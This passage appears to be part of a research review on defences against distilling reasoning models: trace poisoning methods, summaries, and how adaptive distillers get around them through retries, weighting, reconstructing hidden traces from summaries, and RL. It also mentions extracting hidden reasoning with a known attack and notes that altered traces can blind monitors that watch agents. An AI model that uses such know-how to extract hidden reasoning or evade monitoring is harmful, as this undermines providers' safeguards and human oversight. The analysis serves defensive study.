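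In the ticket trace from earlier, TraceGuard would delete "Hmm, is there a discount?" and "Wait, let me check that." but keep all the arithmetic and the answer. A student would see the discount applied but not the question that led the teacher to look for it. The edit makes the trace slightly less fluent, though, because the next sentence, "Twelve is more than ten, so yes, 25% off", answers the deleted question.

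PART removes much the same language on the theory that readers don't need it. TraceGuard also tested whether student models need it, by deleting a similar amount of text in randomly chosen sentences for comparison. The random deletions did far less harm than removing this language, which is good evidence that student models learn something useful from phrases such as "Wait".

*Protecting the Trace*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), presents TraceGuard in nearly the same words, so the two papers describe one method. *Protecting the Trace* stresses that TraceGuard is a black-box method, which needs neither heavy fine-tuning nor gradients from a proxy student. Needing only the finished text is a real advantage over antidistillation sampling, which requires a proxy with the same vocabulary as the teacher. The contrast with DOGe is weaker, since DOGe trains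 only one layer for 100 steps.

The next table compares TraceGuard with antidistillation sampling on MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. Perplexity is computed with another Llama model and averaged over traces, with the standard deviation after the ± sign. The two distances measure how much each altered trace differs from a normal one for the same question, the first using their distinctive short phrases and the second using their embeddings. Both are zero for identical traces.

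| Traces | Teacher | Student | Perplexity | Phrase distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.9% | 20.9% | 3.27 ± 0.65 | – | – |
| Sampling, λ = 0.08 | 60.0% | 16.2% | 2.97 ± 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sampling, λ = 0.13 | 46.9% | 14.3% | 2.72 ± 2.23 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| TraceGuard, k = 10 | 66.9% | 18.2% | 3.65 ± 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| TraceGuard, k = 50 | 66.9% | 15.8% | 4.47 ± 1.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

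The last row shows TraceGuard's best result. The student trained on its traces does slightly worse than the one trained on mildly antidistilled traces, and the teacher loses no accuracy because TraceGuard deletes sentences after the teacher has finished. But this result requires deleting up to 50 sentences per trace, about 35% of the text. With a limit of ten, the student loses less than three points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the same student fell from 49.2% to 49.1% with ten deletions and to 38.2% with 50.

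TraceGuard scores better on the two distances because its traces are edited copies of the normal trace, so most of their phrases match. Antidistillation sampling writes a new trace. This difference has little to do with detection, since two normal traces for the same question would also differ in wording, and a distiller has no original to compare with. Perplexity is a more realistic measure because anyone can compute it from the text alone. TraceGuard raises average perplexity, while antidistillation sampling lowers it because repetitive text is easy to predict. A filter that discarded only high-perplexity traces would keep many of the most repetitive ones.

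The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Flash to rate 32 traces of each kind from 1 to 10 for coherence and naturalness, with the original, normal trace shown for comparison. Normal traces averaged 9.6, TraceGuard's traces with only ten deletions (k = 10) averaged 7.3, and antidistilled traces with λ = 0.08 averaged 3.1.

A theorem covers deletion as well. If each token depends only on the previous m tokens, and every token in a fixed vocabulary always has at least probability γ, then deleting k stretches of text produces a divergence of at most

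k × m × ln(1/γ)

The length of the deleted stretches doesn't affect the theorem's ceiling, but the ceiling is too high to reassure an owner. With ten deletions, a memory of only 100 tokens and γ of one in a thousand, it is about 6,900. An ideal detector would be nearly certain at 7, where the altered version typically fits the text about 1,100 times better than the normal one. The theorem is a reason to make fewer deletions, but it doesn't show that ten are safe.

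The keyword shortcut also depends on how often the teacher uses those keywords, so it would remove few sentences from the traces of a model that seldom writes "Wait". The current version, TARS, instead finds influential sentences using the teacher's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. This requires running the teacher once more over each trace. On the 2,470 MATH problems, TARS removed 22% of the text, left accuracy at 56.0% and added no repetition. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it didn't make the student worse.

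### CALA adds an adjustable correction

Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters (CALA) address how making text harder to learn from can conflict with keeping it useful. DOGe leaves the balance between these goals to trial and error, and a fixed λ may let one dominate the other.

CALA leaves the whole teacher unchanged and adds a small network, the adapter, that corrects its token scores:

new scores = original scores + δ × adapter's correction

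During adapter training δ is 1. Afterwards the owner can set it anywhere between 0, which restores the original teacher, and 1.

The training signal for protection comes from a proxy student. Each training step temporarily changes the proxy's weights to make it slightly worse at predicting the teacher's traces, then moves the teacher's probabilities towards the worsened proxy's predictions. The pull is strongest where those predictions are most uncertain. Only the proxy's 50 most likely tokens are considered, which keeps out wildly inappropriate words.

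Two other terms keep the text useful. One holds the corrected probabilities close to the teacher's original ones, and the other holds them close to a prediction from one of the teacher's middle layers, which the researchers expect to favour smooth, ordinary continuations.

To combine the goals, let u be the direction of change that best preserves usefulness and a the direction that best improves protection. CALA moves the adapter along u + c·a, where

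c = max(0, κ − ⟨u, a⟩ / |a|²)

and κ is 0.5. Suppose the adapter had only two weights, with a = (2, 0). If u is (3, 1), the fraction is 6/4 = 1.5, so c is 0 and the adapter simply follows u, which already improves protection enough. If u is (−1, 1), the fraction is −0.5 and c is 1. The adapter then moves along (1, 1), which improves protection but no longer improves usefulness, since the inner product of (1, 1) and u is zero. Adding c·a is the smallest change to u that guarantees a minimum amount of progress on protection, at least for a very small step.

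*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* tests the method with the usual DeepSeek teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. It trains the adapter on 6,800 math problems. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, scored fluency from 1 to 100. The results are averages over three runs on GSM8K.

| Setting | CALA: teacher | CALA: student | CALA: fluency | Sampling: teacher | Sampling: student | Sampling: fluency |
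|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.4% | 56.1% | 97.5 | 89.2% | 60.5% | 96.4 |
| Second | 83.0% | 52.2% | 94.1 | 84.5% | 56.3% | 88.5 |
| Third | 79.9% | 47.7% | 87.5 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 64.5 |
| Strongest | 68.2% | 39.2% | 79.3 | 66.3% | 40.4% | 36.6 |

CALA's traces are much more readable at strong settings, and its students do slightly worse. But the mildest setting offers almost no protection. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.9 gave an equally accurate teacher and a student at 57.5%, and the 1.4-point gap between the two students is smaller than the variation between runs. At the second setting, the student scores about five points lower than with ordinary sampling, and the teacher six points lower. An owner who wants to push the student below the 43.5% it scored without distillation has to accept a teacher that gets almost a third of the problems wrong.

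The teacher's score can also be sensitive to small changes in δ. In single runs at the same temperature, raising δ from 0.25 to 0.80 lowered the score from 89.7% to 79.2%, and raising it to 0.85 lowered the score to 65.1%.

CALA was less effective in other tests. On MMLU, the student scored 25.6% without distillation, 51.2% with ordinary traces and 47.0% with CALA at full strength, so it kept over four-fifths of the benefit. On MATH, even ordinary traces raised the student's score by less than five points, so there was little benefit for CALA to remove. When the student was Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 67.7% on GSM8K with the strongest CALA setting and 54.3% with antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling had an advantage in that test because its proxy was also Qwen2.5-3B.

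CALA is clearly more efficient. A batch took 31.5 seconds, 22% longer than with the teacher alone, and peak memory hardly rose. It doesn't run a proxy after training.

The fluency score measures only surface quality, because the judge had to ignore whether the reasoning was correct. The judge also had to give at most 24 points to any trace with non-English characters. This cap affects the typical failures of antidistillation sampling more than those of CALA, such as a stray "absurd" at the start of a sentence. One CALA trace at a strong setting consists of about a thousand blank lines followed by the correct answer, which the scoring software extracted.

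The researchers therefore also read 100 traces without knowing which method had produced each one. At a teacher accuracy of about 79%, 36 of 50 CALA traces had correct, consistent and complete reasoning, compared with 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Six of the 42 CALA traces with correct answers had incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete reasoning, which a fluency score would not reveal.

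### Comparing the methods

The table gives one moderate setting for each method. Changes are in percentage points.

| Method | When it alters the trace | What it needs | Teacher | Student | Judge's view of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling (λ = 0.08) | At every token | Two runs of a proxy per token | −6.9, MATH | −4.7, MATH | 3.1 out of 10; normal 9.6 |
| TraceGuard (k = 10) | After the trace is finished | Finished text only | 0, MATH | −2.7, MATH | 7.3 out of 10; normal 9.6 |
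| DOGe (λ = 0.00003) | Through prior training of the last layer | Teacher's weights; proxy in training | +1.5, GSM8K | −12.9, GSM8K | 22% unnatural; no normal rate |
| CALA (second setting) | Through a trained adapter | Teacher's internal state; proxy in training | −6.4, GSM8K | −5.3, GSM8K | 94 out of 100; ordinary sampling 97 |

Only the first two rows come from the same experiment. DOGe's student is a third the size of the others, and its drop in accuracy may be measured against a student without distillation. CALA's changes are relative to ordinary sampling at temperature 0.9. A student's accuracy also starts higher on GSM8K than on MATH, so it can fall further.

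The judges differ even more than the benchmarks. One judge gives antidistillation sampling 3.1 out of 10 and another gives it 96 out of 100, each at a setting its paper treats as mild. Much of the gap probably comes from λ, which was five times higher in the first test, but the judges were also asked different questions. One compared each trace with a normal one, and the other read each trace alone and looked for repetition and garbage.

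### Any difference can give the poison away

Better engineering can make altered traces harder to detect, but not impossible to detect. If they had exactly the same distribution as normal traces, a student would learn the same things from them. Traces that harm the student must therefore be distributed differently, and a distiller can in principle find the difference.

A small difference is hard to see in a single trace. If the divergence between altered and normal traces is d, even an ideal detector that reads one trace guesses correctly at most

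½ + ½ √(d/2)

of the time, assuming that half of the traces are altered. For d = 0.01 that is 53.5%, barely better than tossing a coin. But divergence adds up over independent traces. In a set of 10,000 it reaches 100, and an ideal detector could tell almost for certain whether somebody had altered the whole set. Distillers collect traces in bulk because a student needs many examples, and the same bulk exposes a faint pattern.

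In TraceGuard, ten deletions raise average perplexity from 3.27 to 3.65, which is well within the normal spread for one trace. With 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered traces, however, the gap would be about 11 times its standard error, so even a detector as crude as perplexity could tell the two sets apart. Counting sentences that begin with "Wait" would probably work even better, as a similar count did against PART.

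The distiller's main difficulty is getting normal traces for comparison. If an owner alters every customer's traces, there may be no normal ones, and an odd style in a new model's traces could be natural to that model. If the owner alters traces only for suspected accounts, the distiller can collect normal ones through an account that looks innocent.

Detection also helps a distiller more against some methods than others. A distiller that finds 900 repeated characters in a trace can delete them and keep the sound reasoning before them. If it discovers that sentences are missing, it still has to write them or find another way to teach the student model when to stop and check.

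## Tests against a distiller who adapts

Most of the results so far come from one simple procedure. Researchers ask the teacher each question once, fine-tune a student on every reply and test the student immediately. A real distiller can also delete junk replies, ask questions again, favour the best traces, reconstruct missing steps and train the student further with RL. In 2026, several groups tested protection against distillers that do some of this and usually found much less of it than the original tests suggested.

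### When a defence counts as broken

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can be judged only against a specified distiller. They describe a distiller as (Q, D, P), where Q is the number of requests it can send and D is the number of different questions it has. P is the interface profile, which covers what the provider lets customers send, how it processes replies and what it sends back. They don't count work on the distiller's own computers, because the provider can't limit it.

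Earlier tests set Q equal to D without comment. But writing a good question takes much more work than resending it, so a distiller may well be able to send several requests for each question.

"Broken" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a student does as well with the altered traces as it would with the originals, so the defence doesn't hinder the distiller. It can also mean that the student does worse than that but better than it would with no traces, so the defence makes the data less useful but the distiller still wants it. Some disagreements about antidistillation arise because researchers use the word in these different senses.

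Libon and colleagues worry that lawyers and regulators will rely on defences that passed only the easy test. They also cite a blogger's analysis of leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the analysis, Anthropic's servers silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions. Libon and colleagues class this as a defence against distillation. It is closer to poisoning than a summary is, although it adds false material to the model's input rather than rewriting its reasoning.

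### Deleting and retrying

Libon and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling. They reran the school mathematics experiment by Savani and colleagues, which has 5,231 questions, and changed only what the distiller did. They tested the sampling at five strengths, and the teacher's accuracy was at least 70% at each.

Deleting the repeated passages before training helped the distiller a great deal. With the original procedure, students trained on traces from the stronger settings did worse than the undistilled model. After the deletions, students beat it at all five settings. Deleting the passages requires no extra requests and no knowledge of how the defence works.

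Retrying helped only when the distiller had more requests than questions. With the number of requests, Q, fixed at 5,231, each retry meant skipping another question, and the students did no better than with deletion alone. With twice as many requests as questions, students at the three mildest settings came close to the accuracy that ordinary sampling gives, and a defence that had seemed to cut a student's accuracy by 40% now cut it by a few percent.

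An owner might respond by limiting retries, but honest customers retry too. Libon and colleagues propose a "matched-utility budget", which gives the distiller as many requests as a customer would need to get the right answers. If the teacher solves each question 70% of the time, a customer needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average, and 5,231 questions take about 7,470 requests. The true number is higher, because a few hard questions take many attempts. A stronger defence makes the teacher fail more often, so the budget allows the distiller more retries. Libon and colleagues estimated from their other runs, without measuring it directly, that students with this budget would recover nearly all their accuracy at the stronger settings.

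All these retries depend on knowing which answers are wrong. School mathematics problems come with an answer key, but unsolved research questions or legal problems don't, so a distiller would have to trust a vote among several replies or pay for a separate check. For programming problems, a distiller can often run the code to see whether it works.

The last experiment used a feature, offered by some providers, that lets a customer write the opening of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Starting every reply with one ordinary word raised student accuracy by about five percentage points, and with more requests it brought students close to normal at all five settings. Libon and colleagues found that the text after a plausible opening was much less noisy. DeepSeek offers this feature. Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so an owner can close this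 gap if it is willing to remove the feature for all customers.

### Giving useful traces more weight

Deletion removes text that is obviously bad. Allouah and colleagues tested a distiller that grades every trace and learns more from the better ones. The distiller takes a small batch of traces and estimates the value v of each, meaning how much a small training step on it would improve the student on a separate set of problems. It then trains on the whole batch, giving each trace a weight proportional to

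e^(ηv)

where η controls how picky the distiller is. At η = 0 all traces count equally.

This is the reverse of the owner's best defence, which multiplies each reply's normal probability by e^(−λv). If the distiller knows v exactly and chooses η = λ, the combined effect is

normal probability × e^(−λv) × e^(ηv) = normal probability

and the defence cancels out. Suppose the teacher would normally answer the ticket problem with a clear trace half the time and a rambling one half the time, with values of 2 and 0. At λ = 1 the owner releases the clear trace only 12% of the time. The distiller multiplies its weight by e² ≈ 7.4, and the two kinds count equally again.

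In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because the distiller has only a rough estimate of v, and if the defence leaves very few clear traces, no weighting can make up for the shortage. Grading each trace also takes extra computation. Even so, the effect was large. The table shows one setting of each defence, with the usual DeepSeek teacher and Llama student.

| Benchmark and defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, adaptive weights | Time to generate |
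|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score by 23 points when all traces were weighted equally, but by only 5 points when they were weighted unequally. The teacher's score also fell by 5 points, so the defence hurt the owner's customers about as much as it hurt a distiller who used unequal weighting. Unequal weighting made no difference when there was no defence, so its benefit came from counteracting the defence rather than from improving training in general. The MATH results show the same pattern but are noisier, especially for the product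 of experts, where the gain from weighting is barely larger than the uncertainty.

The product of experts is a cheaper defence that Allouah and colleagues derived from the same theory. They took a reply to be valuable when the teacher rates it much more likely than a proxy student does, which leads to

probability of v ∝ T(v)^(1−γ) × S(v)^γ

Here v is again a candidate token, T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the proxy give it, and γ sets the strength of the defence. This method runs the proxy once per token, and its traces stay more readable because it favours tokens that are plausible under both models. Its inherent drawback is that it suppresses the teacher most where the teacher outperforms a small model, which is where a paying customer most needs its help.

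Allouah and colleagues also tested weighting against trace rewriting and concluded that the problem isn't specific to antidistillation sampling. Their distiller never asked a new question, retried an old one or repaired a trace, so they regard its results as a minimum for what a distiller could achieve. A distiller that combined weighting with the retries of Libon and colleagues would probably do better.

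### Rebuilding hidden reasoning

Weighting requires access to reasoning traces, but most large providers now show only summaries. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) asked whether a distiller could construct suitable reasoning from what remains visible. They call their method trace inversion and describe it in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter "inversion model" on the output of an open model that shows its reasoning. It learned to produce the full reasoning trace from the question, summary and answer. They then gave it answers and summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which hides its reasoning. The inversion model wrote a plausible trace for each of 10,000 questions, and they trained a student model on the result. The invented traces need not match GPT-5 mini's own, as long as the student learns from them.

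The student in the table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and JEEBench draws on the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes. The open models were DeepSeek-R1 and a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it.

| Training text for the student | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0% | 21.5% |
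| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| Traces inferred with R1's help | 77.6% | 42.3% |
| R1's own traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |
| Traces inferred with the weak model's help | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |

Zhang and colleagues highlight that scores rose from 56.8% to 77.6% and from 11.7% to 42.3% when they trained the student on inferred traces rather than on answers and summaries alone. But training on answers and summaries had made the student much worse. Compared with the original student, the gains are 6.4 and 14.0 points, which is still a lot for an attack that cost about $70 in OpenAI fees.

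The row below shows that a distiller with access to R1 could do slightly better by training on R1's own traces, without querying GPT-5 mini at all. R1 was about as good as GPT-5 mini on both tests, so the distiller had little to gain from GPT-5 mini. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect inversion to be useful when the hidden model is much stronger than any open one.

The experiment with the weak model is a better test of that claim. Training on the weak model's own traces lowered the student's scores, and training on traces inferred with its help gave scores 10 and 12 points higher than that. The difference must come from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. But the student ended only 2 to 3 points above where it started, and its score on a programming benchmark fell from 28.9% to 25.6%. With a Llama student, the inferred traces were no better on MATH500 than the weak model's own.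 The experiment shows that the answers and summaries contain useful information, but not yet that a distiller can use it to close a large gap.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the summaries help a distiller, with R1 as the hidden model and the weak model as the distiller's helper. The student scored 66.4% on MATH500 when the inversion model saw only R1's answers, 71.8% when the inversion model also saw summaries, and 79.8% when the student trained on R1's real traces. On JEEBench the scores were 29.7%, 36.3% and 44.8%. Removing the summaries would therefore have reduced this distiller's gains, and showing the real traces would have increased them considerably. However, all these students were trained only by fine-tuning, and a serious lab would train them further.

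### Why RL follows distillation

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Shidan Javaheri and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, argue that every earlier test stopped too soon, because a distiller can go on to train the model with reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek built R1 through three cycles of distillation and RL, using each improved model to write better training data for the next. Anthropic says Xiaomi used Claude's output for both fine-tuning and RL, which also suggests that the combination is realistic.

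Javaheri and colleagues first checked that a distiller has good reason to use both distillation and RL. They trained models on the same mathematics questions by distillation, by RL, and, for models of up to 3 billion parameters, by distillation followed by RL. RL alone beat distillation alone for every model except one, and the combination beat either. The result for RL alone is surprising, since fine-tuning corrects a student at every token, whereas the RL used here gave feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Other researchers have found that distillation beats RL. The teacher was modest, in most cases a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and distillation might have beaten RL with a much stronger one. A distiller would then have more reason to distill, but would still have reason to continue with RL.

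To explain why the two work well together, Javaheri and colleagues looked at how often a student solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If its chance on each attempt is p, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 0.6% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so RL will almost never have a success to reward. If distillation raises the success rate to 2%, the student's test score barely changes, but its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises to about 73%, and RL can then make that success more common.

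In the experiments, distillation raised pass@k for large k more than RL did, while RL raised single-attempt accuracy more. The fine-tuning loss helps explain the difference. It becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher wrote, so training spreads the student's probability over many approaches, including some it uses badly. RL then concentrates that probability on the approaches that work.

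A test given right after distillation measures how reliably the student answers, but the distiller cares about which solutions the student can now produce at all.

### Poison that fades

Javaheri and colleagues applied this to antidistillation sampling. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with RL, and the student was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They used three strengths of poison, which caused relative drops of 10%, 30% and 86% in the teacher's accuracy. A teacher that normally solved 60% of problems would solve 54%, 42% and about 8% at these strengths.

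Before RL, the students trained on poisoned traces did worse than the student trained on normal traces, as earlier papers had found. After RL, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a student that had gone through RL without any distillation, so RL alone does not explain their performance, and the poisoned traces had still helped them.

Only the strongest poison had a lasting effect. Javaheri and colleagues attribute that effect to the student having had a very bad teacher, so it hardly counts as a success for the defence. They consider even the mildest setting impractical for a company, since few customers would accept a model that solves 10% fewer problems.

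This evidence comes from one small student in the Qwen family, and the paper warns that some Qwen models respond to RL in ways that other models don't. Antidistillation sampling also wasn't designed to survive later training. An owner could in principle choose tokens that lower a student's pass@k, so that the student could no longer find good methods, but none of these papers reports trying this.

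The same criticism applies to the companies' evaluations. Javaheri and colleagues list section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report among the tests that measured students right after distillation. A reassuring result from such a test doesn't establish much about a lab that then uses RL, but a worrying result would probably still hold, since the lab could only improve its student further.

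### Summaries after RL

The paper's larger claim is about summaries, which providers use in practice. The distiller again turns each summary and answer into a full trace, but by a simpler method than trace inversion. Javaheri and colleagues used an ordinary 3-billion-parameter Llama model without training it for the task.

They began with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a teacher whose traces they could see. Another model summarized each step of those traces, giving the main results but not the full derivations. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, chosen partly because Llama models are less prone to misleading gains under RL. After fine-tuning, the student trained on traces rebuilt from the summaries did worse than the one trained on real traces. After RL, the two were essentially level on MATH500 and Minerva, another set of hard mathematics problems, and both beat a student trained without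 distillation.

They then repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries these companies supply. Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's were the longest. For comparison, the researchers used a known attack to extract the real traces from the Claude and OpenAI models. Students trained on rebuilt traces again did about as well after RL as students trained on real ones. Google had already blocked the attack, so the researchers could not make this comparison for Gemini, but they expected the same result. The companies knew of the results before publication and agreed to their release.

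Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge two main limits of these experiments. No student trained with RL had more than 3 billion parameters, and every task was mathematics.

The size limit could affect the conclusion itself as well as how widely it applies. A small model can learn only so much, so two students that have both learned all they can will score the same even if one had better material. A student a hundred times larger might be able to use what the summaries leave out. Javaheri and colleagues reply that a summary leaks information whatever the size of the model, but accept that nobody has shown whether the missing part matters more for large models.

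Reasoning is also easy to rebuild in mathematics. A solution usually contains its own main steps, so the answer and the summary together cover most of the reasoning. For problems of this difficulty, even a 3-billion-parameter model can often get from one stated result to the next. On GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, training on rebuilt traces sometimes made student models forget more of what they already knew. The main comparison leaves GSM8K out.

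### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's experiment followed two months later, using coding and defensive security tasks. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries, even after "lightweight" RL, but does not say by how much.

OpenAI has a strong interest in this result, because its new defences against reasoning extraction are much less useful if distillers can learn just as well from what it still shows. The result also appears in a document that argues for protecting exact traces. That is no reason to dismiss it. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other.

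The Oxford and OpenAI results most likely differ because their students trained on different things. The Oxford student trained on full-length traces that another model had rebuilt from summaries. As O'Shei describes it, OpenAI trained its comparison students on the summaries themselves, and a little RL may not be enough to teach such students long reasoning again. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation well, since their student scored 21 points higher on MATH500 when trained on inferred traces than when trained on summaries. If this is the whole difference, a distiller could close the gap OpenAI found by adding one step, rebuilding full-length traces from the summaries before training.

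The amount of RL could matter as well. Javaheri and colleagues also saw a gap right after fine-tuning, but it closed during RL. OpenAI's gap may still have been closing when its lightweight RL ended.

The type of task could make a more lasting difference. When a model debugs code, the trace shows why it opened one file before another, what it expected to find and how it ruled out a theory, none of which appears in the finished patch. A small model can fill in the arithmetic between two steps of a school problem, but it can't infer which of several plausible causes a stronger model ruled out, or how. Javaheri and colleagues believe their attack would also work on tasks like debugging, because a model that acts in many steps reveals many intermediate outputs, but they didn't test this.

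OpenAI may also have used larger students or a teacher that was further ahead of them, and either would let the students learn more from exact traces. If so, the gap would matter most when a well-funded lab copies a frontier model, which is what owners fear most.

OpenAI's result ranks exact traces above summaries, but it doesn't show that a student trained with summaries did no better than one trained with neither summaries nor traces. Both papers are consistent with summaries helping a distiller substantially and exact traces helping more on difficult practical work. The missing experiment would train a student on rebuilt traces of coding and security tasks, with as much RL as a real lab would use.

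### Can a single reply be both useful and safe?

Javaheri and colleagues make a general argument about what they call response-level defences, which handle each reply on its own and include summaries, antidistillation sampling and rewriting. They argue that a reply useful to a customer contains much of the information in the reasoning behind it, and that a distiller can use this information to build an approximate trace. Even a poor trace is enough if it gets the student to succeed occasionally, because RL can then improve the student further.

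The owner can remove information, but then customers lose it too. A mathematician who asks for a proof wants the same steps as a distiller who asks for one, and the owner often can't tell from a single request which of them is asking. If one company leaves steps out, its customers can go to another.

The argument is strong against defences meant to keep everything a reader would want, such as PART. It is weaker as a claim that response-level defences must always fail. Many customers want only a result, such as the price of twelve tickets, and a bare answer of £126 teaches a student model very little. The argument's second step also assumes that the distiller has a model able to fill the gaps. A skilled reader can follow a terse proof that a beginner can't, even though both have the same page. The further the teacher is ahead of the distiller's best model, the harder the gaps are for that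 model to fill.

Some response-level defences withhold the information entirely. Claude Fable 5 refuses many cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues note Anthropic's report that this defeated a rival's attempt to distil the model's skills in that field. A refusal leaves the distiller nothing to reconstruct, but it also denies help to honest security researchers. Anthropic evidently accepts that drawback for one dangerous subject but could hardly accept it for mathematics.

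Defenders of antidistillation can reply that it doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes distillation cost more than the result is worth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that what a student gains depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much computing power it has. A defence that doubles the number of requests needed or adds a round of repairs uses up some of both. Libon and colleagues similarly suggest choosing a realistic Q by comparing the cost of an attack with that of the distiller's next-best option, such as training a comparable model without the teacher.

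The extra cost needed to deter a distiller depends on the distiller's budget. The 10,000 replies that Zhang and colleagues collected cost about $70 at GPT-5 mini's price of $2 per million output tokens. At Anthropic's price of $50 for Fable, replies of the same length would cost roughly $1,750. A graduate student might be unwilling to pay that twice. A large lab needing ten million replies would pay about $1.75 million for a second set, which is less than a third of DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost. Rebuilding traces is cheaper still, and Javaheri and colleagues expect it to cost far less than the RL that follows.

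The risk of detection may limit a distiller more than money does, though. Every extra request has to go through an account, and a campaign that needs twice as many requests is easier to notice. A weak response-level defence could therefore still be useful to a model owner who watches for campaigns.

### Looking across many requests

Javaheri and colleagues recommend more work on batch-level defences, which examine groups of related requests. A single request for a proof reveals almost nothing about its sender, but a student doing homework is unlikely to send ten thousand requests that cover every branch of a textbook, in the same format and at all hours.

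This approach also covers abuses that altered traces can't hinder. A lab that uses Claude only as a grader still produces a pattern of requests, and so does a program that automatically searches for ways around a model's safety rules by sending it huge numbers of slightly different prompts.

The difficulty is that distillers spread their requests out. The February 2026 figures from Anthropic work out at some 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many. Suppose each request is only slightly more typical of a distiller than of a customer, and adds 0.01 to the logarithm of the odds. If the requests are independent, the evidence from one account multiplies the odds by

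e^(670 × 0.01) ≈ 800

If only one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, an account with this much evidence against it has about a 45% chance of belonging to one, and an owner that banned every such account would ban more customers than distillers. If the distiller uses ten times as many accounts, the evidence from each only doubles the odds. The owner then has to link accounts through payment details, network addresses or shared sets of questions before it can combine their evidence. Linking them is even harder when labs forward their own customers' questions.

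The other problem is that providers respond slowly. Javaheri and colleagues conclude from the published reports that providers have mostly recognized campaigns afterwards instead of stopping them as they happened. In the July campaign against OpenAI, about three weeks passed between the first observed activity and the shutdown, and the operators kept whatever they had extracted by then.

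## What legitimate users lose

Few legitimate users can pay engineers to repair altered traces, as a distiller can, so most have to use the traces as the provider displays them. What they lose depends on why they wanted the reasoning and on whether the provider shortened or poisoned it.

### People who check answers

Users check an answer by looking for the step that went wrong. When the model in the ticket problem gives the discount to only two of the twelve people, the full trace includes 2 × £10.50 = £21, and anyone who knows the rule can see the mistake. A summary such as "Applied the group discount and worked out the total" fits the wrong total of £161 as well as the right one.

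Poisoned traces can also make answers harder to check. DOGe's traces can make a good answer look doubtful. The technical rewrites by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues are hardest for non-specialists to follow, and they probably need the most help checking answers.

It is less clear how many mistakes readers catch by reading the trace, and the questionnaire about PART didn't test this. Long, confident reasoning might even persuade some readers to accept a wrong answer. Readers can also check many answers more quickly in other ways, such as by running code. They probably depend on the trace most when there is no quicker check, as with a long legal argument.

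### Developers who watch agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Its developer may read the reasoning to find out why a run failed, or have software scan it and stop the run when something looks wrong. O'Shei objects to OpenAI's restrictions because he says the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Without it, he argues, a bad run continues for longer and may do something destructive before anyone notices. He gives no example, but OpenAI partly agrees that the reasoning is valuable. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company describes it as a potentially richer signal for monitoring than actions and final outputs alone.

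A summary might leave out the sentence that would have alerted the user to a problem. Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, which developers can choose to display. In an example in *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer guide, the model writes that it has confirmed the cause of a bug and names the file it is about to edit. That could be enough for a user to stop a bad edit, but it doesn't show which other causes the model considered.

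Poisoning could make an automatic alarm useless if it is triggered by expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning. TraceGuard removes many of the sentences that question the model's plan, so the alarm could fail to go off. DOGe adds needless doubts, which would keep setting it off.

### Researchers who study reasoning

Outside researchers can read the traces of open models such as DeepSeek-R1, but not those of the strongest closed ones. No setting on Claude now returns the raw text. A second model writes the summaries that users see, so a researcher who finds a contradiction in one can't tell which model introduced it. Poisoned traces would also distort measurements. A study of how often a model checks its own work would probably underestimate the rate from TraceGuard's output and overestimate it from DOGe's.

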